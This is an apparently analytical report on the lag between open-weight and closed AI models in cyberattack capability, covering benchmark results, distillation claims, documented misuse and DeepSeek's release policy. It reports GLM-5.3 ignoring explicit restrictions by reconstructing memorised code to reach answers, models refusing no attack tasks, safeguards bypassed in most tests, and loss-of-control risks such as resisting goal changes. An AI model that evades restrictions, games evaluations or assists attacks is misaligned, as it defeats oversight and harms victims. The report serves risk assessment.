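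One of the two tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 for each flaw, along with the patch that repairs it, and then builds the most powerful attack it can. CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches. The early ones include making the program crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

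K3 reached 32% of the milestones and GLM-5.2 24%, while the best American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The gap was widest at the top of the scale, arbitrary code execution, which K3 achieved on none of the 41 flaws and the best American models on 20 on average. This matters more to a victim than the percentages, because arbitrary code execution can give an attacker control of the machine, while a crash is a nuisance.

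K3's lag behind closed models has to be measured from the older closed model it matched, which a comparison with the newest ones leaves out. CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 allows a rough estimate. It lists ExploitBench scores of 57% for Mythos Preview and 41% for GPT-5.5, both from April, so closed models had passed K3's level at least about three months before Moonshot launched it. The estimate is rough partly because scores vary between rounds of testing. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in that report and 24% two weeks later.

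In the other test, The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so step 17 is probably less than half the work. K3 did complete the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to do this, in 3 of 10 runs, followed by GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. The first success by an open model came about three months after the first by a closed one. By then the strongest closed models were succeeding in 6 or 7 runs out of 10.

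UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They describe the findings as preliminary, and they ran only some of their tests. They switched off the service-level safeguards on the American models to measure those models' maximum capabilities. K3's own safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

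Irregular, a private security company, reached similar conclusions with its own copy of the weights. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as the first open model to solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. Every publicly tested model scored zero on it at the end of 2025, and closed models began solving challenges in early 2026. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which requires finding new flaws in real software. Irregular thinks open models now have enough security knowledge and fall short mainly in reliability over long attacks. If so, developers could close the remaining gap by training models to work reliably for longer, without adding hacking knowledge.

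### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. On 8 December AISI compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers three new ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives AISI's results for each range.

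| Range | What the model faces | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Starts inside a small company network with antivirus on every machine | 3 of 10 full attacks; average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 full attacks; average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Starts outside with no password; one vulnerable website, patched machines, fewer user privileges | 1 of 10 full attacks | None of 10; best run reached step 21 of 23 |
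| Zero Energy | A network with no planted route and no known way in | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is the better attacker. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and for 2 in 10 the range is about 3% to 56%. AISI says only that the two models are comparable, and their similar average step counts support that.

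Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also pay for the failures. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, each success costs about $140 at a success rate of 3 in 10 and about $420 at 1 in 10. Both are still small sums compared with a skilled person's wages.

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offers it. K3.1 Pro refused nothing, so AISI did not need to modify or trick it. The comparison therefore shows equal underlying ability, but K3.1 Pro would be more useful to a criminal. Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that the public can download K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic restricts who may use Mythos 5 and monitors their use.

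The simulated networks had no human defenders, and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI had also planted a route in both versions of Doing Life. A real company might notice an intruder at step 5 and lock it out, so success in these ranges does not show that a model can break into a well-defended company. AISI did not test exploit development this time, K3's weakest area in July, so these results do not show whether K3.1 Pro has improved at it.

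K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights somewhat later. AISI concludes that the gap between closed and open models has "broadly held" since July. Open models have become more capable in that time. In June the best one stalled a third of the way through The Last Ones, but by November an open model could sometimes take over a network with up-to-date antivirus. AISI could not be sure that open models would repeat the big jump of April 2026, but they seem to have done so after about the usual delay.

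Closed models have meanwhile improved. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both broken into Zero Energy. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's closed models in 2027.

### Broader measures of the lag

The best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. It compared them using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model available and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better.

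"Not clearly better" is a generous standard. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grows from four months to six. A policy that refers to "the lag" should therefore specify how close counts as a match.

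Epoch's estimate for the period from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so by its measure the general lag has grown slightly, while AISI found that the hacking lag had shrunk. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes an index for hacking alone, on which GLM-5.3, the best open model in October, was 6 to 7 months behind. The same page gives a lag of about 7 months on a test in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI, by contrast, found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind in hacking, where it was comparable with a closed model from February, than overall, where it was comparable only with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Hacking ability therefore doesn't consistently reach open models sooner or later than other abilities.

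The measured lag also depends on the choice of index. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier?* plots the lag over time with Epoch's index, and its curve is visibly different from the one based on Artificial Analysis' index.

*How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. The likely reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests, and Epoch AI suspects that open developers do so more aggressively. It therefore warns that its own estimate of the lag may be too short.

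How far GLM-5.2 trails closed models depends on the test. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, it scored 91.4% in CAISI's tests and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Developers' own comparisons deserve caution. Within a day of K3's launch, scaling01 (2026) counted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests Moonshot published, and Fable 5 on 12. A week later, K3 scored less than half as much as the best American models on ExploitBench.

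Another approach measures a model's ability in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records how long experts need for each task and fits a curve relating that time to a model's chance of success. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. METR evaluates the most advanced models and does not cover every release, but other researchers have applied its method to hacking. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, they estimated the task times with help from ten security professionals and found that GLM-5, Z.ai's February 2026 model, was 5.7 months behind the closed models.

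agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* also found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. A lag of one doubling means that GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could, or roughly an hour and a half of expert work compared with three hours. When the researchers reran GPT-5.3 Codex's failed tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens, its horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at that rate. The token budget can therefore matter more than the lag between open and closed models, and an attacker with patience and money can partly make up for having an older model.

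| Test | Open model | Closed model it matched | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | AISI |
| 70 short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 | AISI |
| Three newer ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 4.5 | Faisal |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | closed models of early 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |
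| Hacking time horizon | GLM-5 | best closed models | 5.7 | 4o4-ai |
| General index | best open model each day | best closed models | 4 (6 if stricter) | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Private tests | various | best closed models | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |

Most of these estimates for hacking fall between four and seven months, even though the groups used different tasks and models. That agreement makes the range a reasonable basis for planning. None of the groups has comparable figures for biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results.

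In the summer of 2026, open models overtook one another within weeks. GLM-5.2 led the open models at hacking when it came out in mid-June. K3's weights followed at the end of July, and it did better on both ExploitBench and The Last Ones. GLM-5.3 came out in August and led Epoch's hacking index by October. If Z.ai alone had withheld GLM-5.2, open access to that level of ability would have come about six weeks later.

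### Distillation

One possible reason for such a short lag is distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can send a closed model many questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. This gives it worked examples of hard problems before it has a model that can solve them. But distillation from a public service cannot start until the closed model has launched, so a developer that relied on it heavily would tend to stay a few months behind.

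In the summer of 2026 Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation without Kratsios's evidence or a response from Moonshot. The article supports the accusation indirectly by pointing out that K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so training on Claude's answers would have given Moonshot plenty of material on programming and general knowledge but very little on building exploits.

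This pattern fits distillation and other explanations equally well. Moonshot may have trained K3 mainly on ordinary programming because its customers pay for that, or tuned it to the public tests. GLM-5.2 showed the reverse pattern in CAISI's tests, with a shorter lag in hacking than in general ability, so blocked answers about hacking cannot explain the results of Chinese models in general. Fable 5 was still one of Anthropic's newest models when the company switched it off for about two weeks in June, and Moonshot launched K3 in mid-July. Distillation from Fable 5 therefore probably had time to influence the last phase of K3's training, but hardly the whole model.

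Developers can also improve their models quickly by spending more on post-training. Z.ai says it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Moonshot gives a similar account of K3.1 Pro. Distillation could still be involved, because a developer would normally add another model's answers during post-training. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls, which would be a separate reason for fast progress.

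Scores alone cannot settle the accusation. Better evidence would be a closed provider's records of accounts that sent huge numbers of systematic requests, along with something linking those accounts to Moonshot. If distillation explains much of the catching up, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking it, but better account checks would gain defenders little time if most of the progress comes from the open developers' own training.

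### What defenders can do in the interval

The lag gives defenders a few months to find and repair flaws in their own systems using the most capable hacking models, while those models are available only with a provider's safeguards. Anthropic took this approach with Mythos Preview in April 2026, starting a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 as a hosted service with safeguards, so its launch was a poor guide to what happens once anyone can run such a model without them. Sceptics who thought Anthropic was exaggerating had pointed out that GPT-5.5 was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview and that no catastrophe followed its launch.

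Defenders get only part of the lag, because their time starts when they gain access to the closed model, which may be weeks after others do. They then have to find the flaws, write fixes and get them installed. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital may have equipment that it cannot easily take out of service or whose manufacturer no longer exists.

Fixing a flaw can temporarily help attackers. Firefox's developers publish a fix in the browser's source code before the update reaches users, so anyone can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Such an attack needs only one click from the victim. Software makers can respond by shipping fixes sooner after publishing them, which matters more now that a downloadable model can write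 such attacks.

AISI's newer ranges give some idea of which defences are worth the effort. K3.1 Pro succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on Doing Life despite antivirus, safer login methods and signed network traffic. With patched machines, fewer privileges and a start from outside the network, it succeeded in 1 of 10, though with so few runs the difference is too small to prove much. It failed every run on Zero Energy, where AISI's reviewers had found no weakness. Ordinary security work therefore still helps against the open models of late 2026, and people watching for alarms should make attacks harder than they were in these tests. The National Cyber Security Centre recommends such basic measures, along with defences that use AI.

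People disagree about whether most organisations can move fast enough. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that a system which has stopped one attack can help to stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic, Papadatos, who thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about different defenders. A few large software companies can repair a product for all their users within four to seven months, but organisations that have to install those repairs on old systems, with few staff, may need longer. These organisations would do better to start before the next closed model comes out than to wait for news that an open one has matched it.

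## What is known about misuse

Researchers measure the capability lag by setting models tasks and recording how far each one gets. These tests measure a model's ability, but they do not establish whether a criminal would achieve more with the model than without it. Establishing that takes a trial comparing people who have a model with people who do not. Records of actual crimes and attacks show whether harm has already happened.

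Most release decisions rest on tests because a developer can get the results before publishing, whereas a trial with people takes months and a record of harm can exist only after people have had the model for a while. Of the three, tests provide the least information about harm.

### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

On 29 September 2026, about a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Anthropic released *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a report on the model's hacking abilities. According to the report, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack) without human help. Anthropic had announced the same ability in its own Mythos Preview in April and restricted access to that model. The report states that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse".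 It concludes that this significantly increases the hacking abilities available to criminals, and adds that defenders can benefit from the model too.

Other groups support the claim about ability. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment that CAISI published on 17 September, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Epoch AI's work on Firefox also supports the claim. Z.ai itself said in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Such a warning is also good advertising, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the problem.

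Irregular ran its own tests on the checkpoint that Z.ai officially released. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of 13 simulated attacks and completed three at least once. Each attack had several dependent stages, so the model had to choose a route, coordinate its steps and recover from failures. Irregular had not recorded a stronger result for an open model. Counting an attack as completed after a single success is a generous standard, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one.

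Tests that ask a model to find planted flaws may overstate how well it finds new ones. Irregular put flaws into open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This does not work for a flaw that nobody has discovered yet, because the remembered version contains it too. The Firefox attacks are better evidence in this respect, since a real attacker would also have both the old code and the repaired code.

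GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, and reached correct answers that way, even when Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises companies to test whether the model follows restrictions before giving it more access. Ignoring restrictions in this way is mainly a problem for legitimate users, because few criminals will care how the model reaches a working answer.

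Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques did not succeed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Irregular's tests support the GLM-5.3 finding, since the model refused nothing in them even without any tricks. The comparison with Claude needs more caution because Claude's safeguards can fail against other techniques. In June the US government acted on reports that someone had got around Fable's guardrails on hacking tasks.

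The two models also have different kinds of protection. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026) notes that a downloaded model has no equivalent of Anthropic's automatic screening and account bans. The reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is stored in the weights. Some of the gap that Anthropic measured would probably remain however carefully Z.ai had trained its model, because it results from publishing the weights. The comparison is therefore relevant to someone deciding whether to publish, but it is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of which company trains its models better.

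Anthropic gains if customers or governments become wary of open models, and its report compares a competitor's product unfavourably with its own. This is a good reason to rely most on findings that other groups have reproduced. By that standard, the claim about ability is solid and the claim about weak refusals is fairly well supported, but the evidence that Claude's safeguards work comes from Anthropic's own tests.

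The public replies mostly returned to the wider argument over openness and concentration of power, which does not affect the test results. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, the release lent credibility to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai restricted access only temporarily, but it published the model's scores on two hacking tests and had vetted security partners evaluate it first.

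Defenders also want the abilities that hacking tests measure. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, tested the earlier GLM-5.2 and found it on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and discovering flaws. Graphistry called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for such work at close to the frontier. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The same ability can therefore do a great deal of good or harm, and nobody can predict the balance from a test score.

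### Kimi K2.5 and willingness to help

How much a model helps someone with bad intentions depends on both its abilities and how often it refuses. Independent researchers measured both in Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released in 2026 without a safety evaluation. They found that its dual-use abilities, which serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests related to weapons.

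If two models have equal knowledge, the one that refuses less is more useful to a person who simply types in a question, and many would-be attackers may never try anything more. The difference matters much less for someone who can remove a model's refusals, or who knows to download a copy with the refusals already removed. A low refusal rate therefore mainly adds risk from unskilled people, and a developer could reduce that risk with better training before release.

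The evaluation shows that outsiders had to discover a basic property of K2.5 after Moonshot had published it, when the finding could no longer change the decision to publish. It does not establish that K2.5 has helped anyone build a weapon, since an accurate answer can be useless to a reader who lacks the equipment or practical skill to act on it. Z.ai also published GLM-5.2 without reporting results on hacking tests, as CAISI noted in its assessment. For Kimi K3, by contrast, UK AISI and CAISI had preliminary results before the weights came out.

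### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial, run in the summer of 2025, that tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work of the kind that worries biosecurity experts. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. A randomly assigned group of 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

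The participants worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own methods and materials. The virus was a harmless one that laboratories commonly use. The judges did not know which participants had used AI. The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, so they could not choose a more striking one afterwards.

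That measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759).

With so few successes, the trial could not have detected a moderate effect. The ratio between the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. The trial found no significant difference, but this does not show that AI had no effect.

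The other results suggest a modest benefit:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded and 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025), but this was one of several comparisons, and some of those will look significant by luck.
- People with AI finished the cell culture task about six days sooner.
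- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with AI had the higher completion rate in 21 of them.
- An analysis that the researchers added after the trial pooled all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They were much worse at the DNA task, where they often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to see it as less useful, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped them.

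Wrong sequences and materials are errors of knowledge and reasoning, which developers have a good chance of reducing in newer models. Text is less suited to teaching someone how to handle delicate cells, so that obstacle may last longer. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored well on biology tests, so their trial is also a reason not to treat high scores, including Kimi K2.5's, as a measure of practical help.

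The trial's main limitation today is the age of its models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 comparable in general ability with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about four months after the trial ended. If the same is true of their ability in biology, anyone can now download a better model than the participants used. The trial doesn't show how much better a novice would do with it. People have also become more skilled at using AI, and the participants had only four hours of training.

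The trial resembles the use of an open model in one respect, because the researchers used versions of the closed models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. A downloaded model also lacks these filters. However, the trial provides no evidence about trained biologists or teams. An expert may need help with only one difficult step, and a model that barely helps a beginner could provide that help.

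The researchers finished the laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Open models also take about six months to catch up with closed ones, so a trial like this will usually describe an earlier generation of models. A developer can still use it to estimate how far test scores exaggerate practical help, and could run smaller trials on a hosted model before publishing the weights. The result gives reason to doubt that mid-2025 models made beginners into competent virologists, but it is a poor basis for declaring a late-2026 model safe to publish.

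### Documented attacks with open models

Criminals and spies have used open-weight models. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG, which attackers had emailed to government officials. The program used a copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, hosted by Hugging Face, to generate commands for collecting information from the infected computer. CERT-UA attributed the campaign with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence.

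Investigators could identify the model because the program contained the model's name and the requests sent to it. They attributed the attack to APT28 separately. The case shows that a capable attacker used an open model in a real operation, but the model probably made little difference, because the commands were ordinary and a competent programmer could have written them in advance.

A month later the security company ESET announced what it called the first ransomware powered by AI. The program, PromptLock, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious code. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their own experiment. ESET had identified the model correctly, but no criminal was involved and there were no victims, so the discovery should not be counted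 as an attack.

Criminals also sell chatbots to one another. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two marketed as WormGPT. It used deceptive prompts to extract their hidden instructions, and concluded that one was built on Mistral's open model Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok, a closed model that customers reach through a hosted service. This is evidence of a market for tools built on both open and closed models, but it does not establish what the buyers did with them.

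The open models in these cases are far smaller than Kimi K3. Qwen2.5-Coder has 32 billion parameters, and gpt-oss-20b about 21 billion. An attacker can run models of that size on cheap hardware, and a larger model may be no better for writing simple commands or fraudulent messages. The clearest documented harm from open weights, fake sexual images of real people, also comes from models small enough to run on a home computer. None of this is much evidence about models with a trillion parameters, whose added danger would lie in attacks that small models cannot carry out.

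### Why misuse of open models is hard to count

Providers of hosted models can trace misuse through their own records. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. If the criminal had used a downloaded model on a private server, each victim might have seen only an intrusion, with nothing to connect it to the other attacks or to AI.

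Investigators can rarely tell from the results of an attack which model was used. A fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code usually looks much the same whichever model wrote it, and a person may have edited it afterwards. LAMEHUG was unusual because it called the model while it was running. If its developers had generated the commands beforehand, investigators would have found only the commands. OpenAI's models were identified as the source of the July break-in at Hugging Face because OpenAI admitted it.

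Misuse is harder to trace to a particular model when people rename the model, compress it or train it further. Companies that host open models may see some misuse, but only by their own customers. Criminal cases reveal more detail, but often a year or more later, and only if the police catch a suspect and search their computer for a model.

The number of known cases therefore depends on detection as well as on misuse:

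reported cases = actual cases × share that someone detects and links to the model

Suppose criminals misuse closed models 100 times and open models 500 times. If providers detect 20% of the misuse on their services, they report 20 cases. If investigators can link only 1% of the open-model misuse to an open model, they report 5. The public record would then contain four times as many cases for closed models, although criminals misused open models five times as often. The real detection rates are unknown, so nobody can tell from the reported cases which kind of model criminals misuse more.

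The benefits of open models are hard to count for the same reason. A company that uses GLM-5.3 to find and repair its own flaws does not have to tell anyone. The public knows that GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face because the company chose to publish an account. Anthropic can report a total for Project Glasswing because it organised the project.

A confirmed case is strong evidence that a kind of misuse is possible and that somebody wanted to attempt it, but a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of safety. This is especially true in the first months after a release, when attackers are still learning to use the model and investigators have had little time to trace them. A developer who cites the lack of known harm from its previous model should therefore also explain how it would have found out about any.

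## Testing a model before its weights are published

Misuse of a downloaded model is so hard to trace that a developer has to learn as much as possible about the danger before publishing the weights. Many developers already test their models before launching them as hosted services, but publishing the weights requires a different test.

### How publication changes the test

A test done before a model's weights are published has to use the model alone, whereas a test for a hosted service should cover the whole service, including its filters, monitoring and account bans. If a hosted model can explain how to make a weapon but the filters reliably block the explanation, the service may be safe enough to launch.

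Testers also have to plan for attackers who can do more than the customers of a hosted service. A customer can try to get around refusals with clever wording, but someone with the weights can remove the refusals and then train the model further on the harmful task. They can also connect it to better tools and let it try thousands of times. Testers can therefore learn very little from a model's refusals about what people could do with it after publication.

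Testing mistakes can also do more harm when the weights are public, because the developer can't withdraw them. Suppose a dangerous model contributes to two serious incidents a month, and its developer takes three months to notice. If the model is hosted, the developer can withdraw it after about six incidents. If the weights are public, the incidents can continue for as long as attackers find the model useful, and at the same rate there would be 48 in two years. A developer should therefore want more certainty before publishing than before hosting. A borderline test result might justify a small, closely watched hosted launch, but it is a reason to keep the weights private.

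### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm to society. The 12-page document, which 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, describes in detail, commits DeepSeek to continuing with open weights but sets conditions for its most capable models. It covers four areas of risk:

- **Cyberattacks:** the model could carry out or support attacks on a large scale.
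- **Chemical and biological risks:** the model could make it easier to design, develop, obtain, release or spread a weapon.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could persuade or deceive large numbers of people, or a few people who make important decisions.
- **Loss of control:** humans could no longer reliably steer, change or shut down the model. This area includes models that copy or improve themselves, resist changes to their goals or seek power.

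According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, DeepSeek asks in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to use that ability, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. It distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that is also inclined to (刘, 2026, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*). For open weights, finding that a model doesn't tend to use a harmful ability is less reassuring than it sounds, because a user can change the model's inclinations by fine-tuning it. Inclinations matter more for loss of control, where the worry is that a model will do something no user wanted.

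DeepSeek assesses hosting and publication separately. Before it publishes a model's weights, it must test the model in all four areas with the service's guardrails switched off. It then compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models. The comparison places the model in one of three tiers in each area. The table combines accounts from 程 and Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

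| Tier | The model's ability in the area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that still work after publication; a test without guardrails; considering a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
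| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek records internally; approval by the ethics committee |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, the levels of risk it will not accept, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), the four areas have five kinds of red line between them, and each depends on where people use the model, who poses the threat and what the model enables them to do. A red line therefore describes a dangerous situation, such as a beginner making a known virus with the model's help, and DeepSeek has to judge how close a test result comes to it.

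For each kind of harm, DeepSeek records its severity and likelihood, how uncertain the estimate is and why, and how much the model adds to the risk, both marginally and cumulatively. Recording the cumulative contribution is a sensible safeguard against overlooking small risks that add up.

DeepSeek can pause a release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous abilities if the remaining risk is unacceptable, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). 观察者网 notes that Alibaba and Tencent have also recently announced measures to reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models.

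### The ethics committee

A new AI ethics committee at DeepSeek must approve the publication of any model in L2 or L3. Its members, of whom there are at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts. It reviews major changes to the policy and receives reports of serious incidents.

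DeepSeek requires its safety testing teams to be independent of the teams that manage releases, ChinaTechNews reports. This should make it harder for someone with a launch date to meet to influence the results. It does less to protect the release decision, because the committee that makes it includes managers and product staff, who may have commercial reasons to want the release. Requiring the committee to have several outside members with a vote would help more than the option of inviting experts.

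It is unclear whether the policy is in force. 观察者网 reported that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website on 4 December, a day after publication. The outlet, which worked from copies other people had saved, gave no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting or reconsidering the text, so a saved copy would help anyone who wants to hold the company to its conditions.

### An invented model in the three tiers

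Suppose a developer tests a new model, X, in each area. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more dangerous ability. To keep the example simple, the same open model and the same closed model lead in every area.

| Area | Model X | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier of X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 50 | 60 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 47 | 45 | 60 | L2 |
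| Manipulation | 40 | 48 | 55 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 28 | 35 | 50 | L1 |
| Average | 44.25 | 44.5 | 56.25 | not used |

X's average is slightly below that of the best open model, which would put it in L1, but X is better at hacking than the best closed model. Its weakness at persuasion does not make it less useful for breaking into a network, so DeepSeek rates each area separately and ignores overall rankings. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) also makes this point.

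X's strictest tier decides what happens to the whole model, because the developer cannot publish the weights for persuasion and keep back those for hacking. The developer therefore has to show that X is a safe distance from the red line for cyberattacks. Suppose its experts judge that a score of 75 on this test would correspond to the red line, and that their measurements could be wrong by 6 points. The margin is then:

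margin = red line − (score + allowance for error) = 75 − (62 + 6) = 7

A margin of 7 points might be enough to publish. But X scored 62 as the developer trained it, with only the filters switched off. If the testers fine-tune X on hacking tasks and its score rises to 70, the margin becomes 75 − (70 + 6) = −1, and the developer should not publish.

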